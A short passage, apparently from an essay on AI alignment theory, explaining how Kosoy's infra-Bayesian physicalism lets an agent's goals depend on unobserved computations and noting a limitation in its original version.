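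Kosoy has tried to remove this restriction. In her infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in 2021, an agent's goals can depend on which computations happen in the world, even if the agent never observes the results. If human experiences are computations, a poisoned person's pain could in principle matter to the agent without any sensor detecting it. But someone still has to specify which computations matter. In the original version, a technical condition also meant that the agent could never count an extra computation as making the world worse, so it could value a healthy person's experiences but couldn't treat pain as bad in itself.
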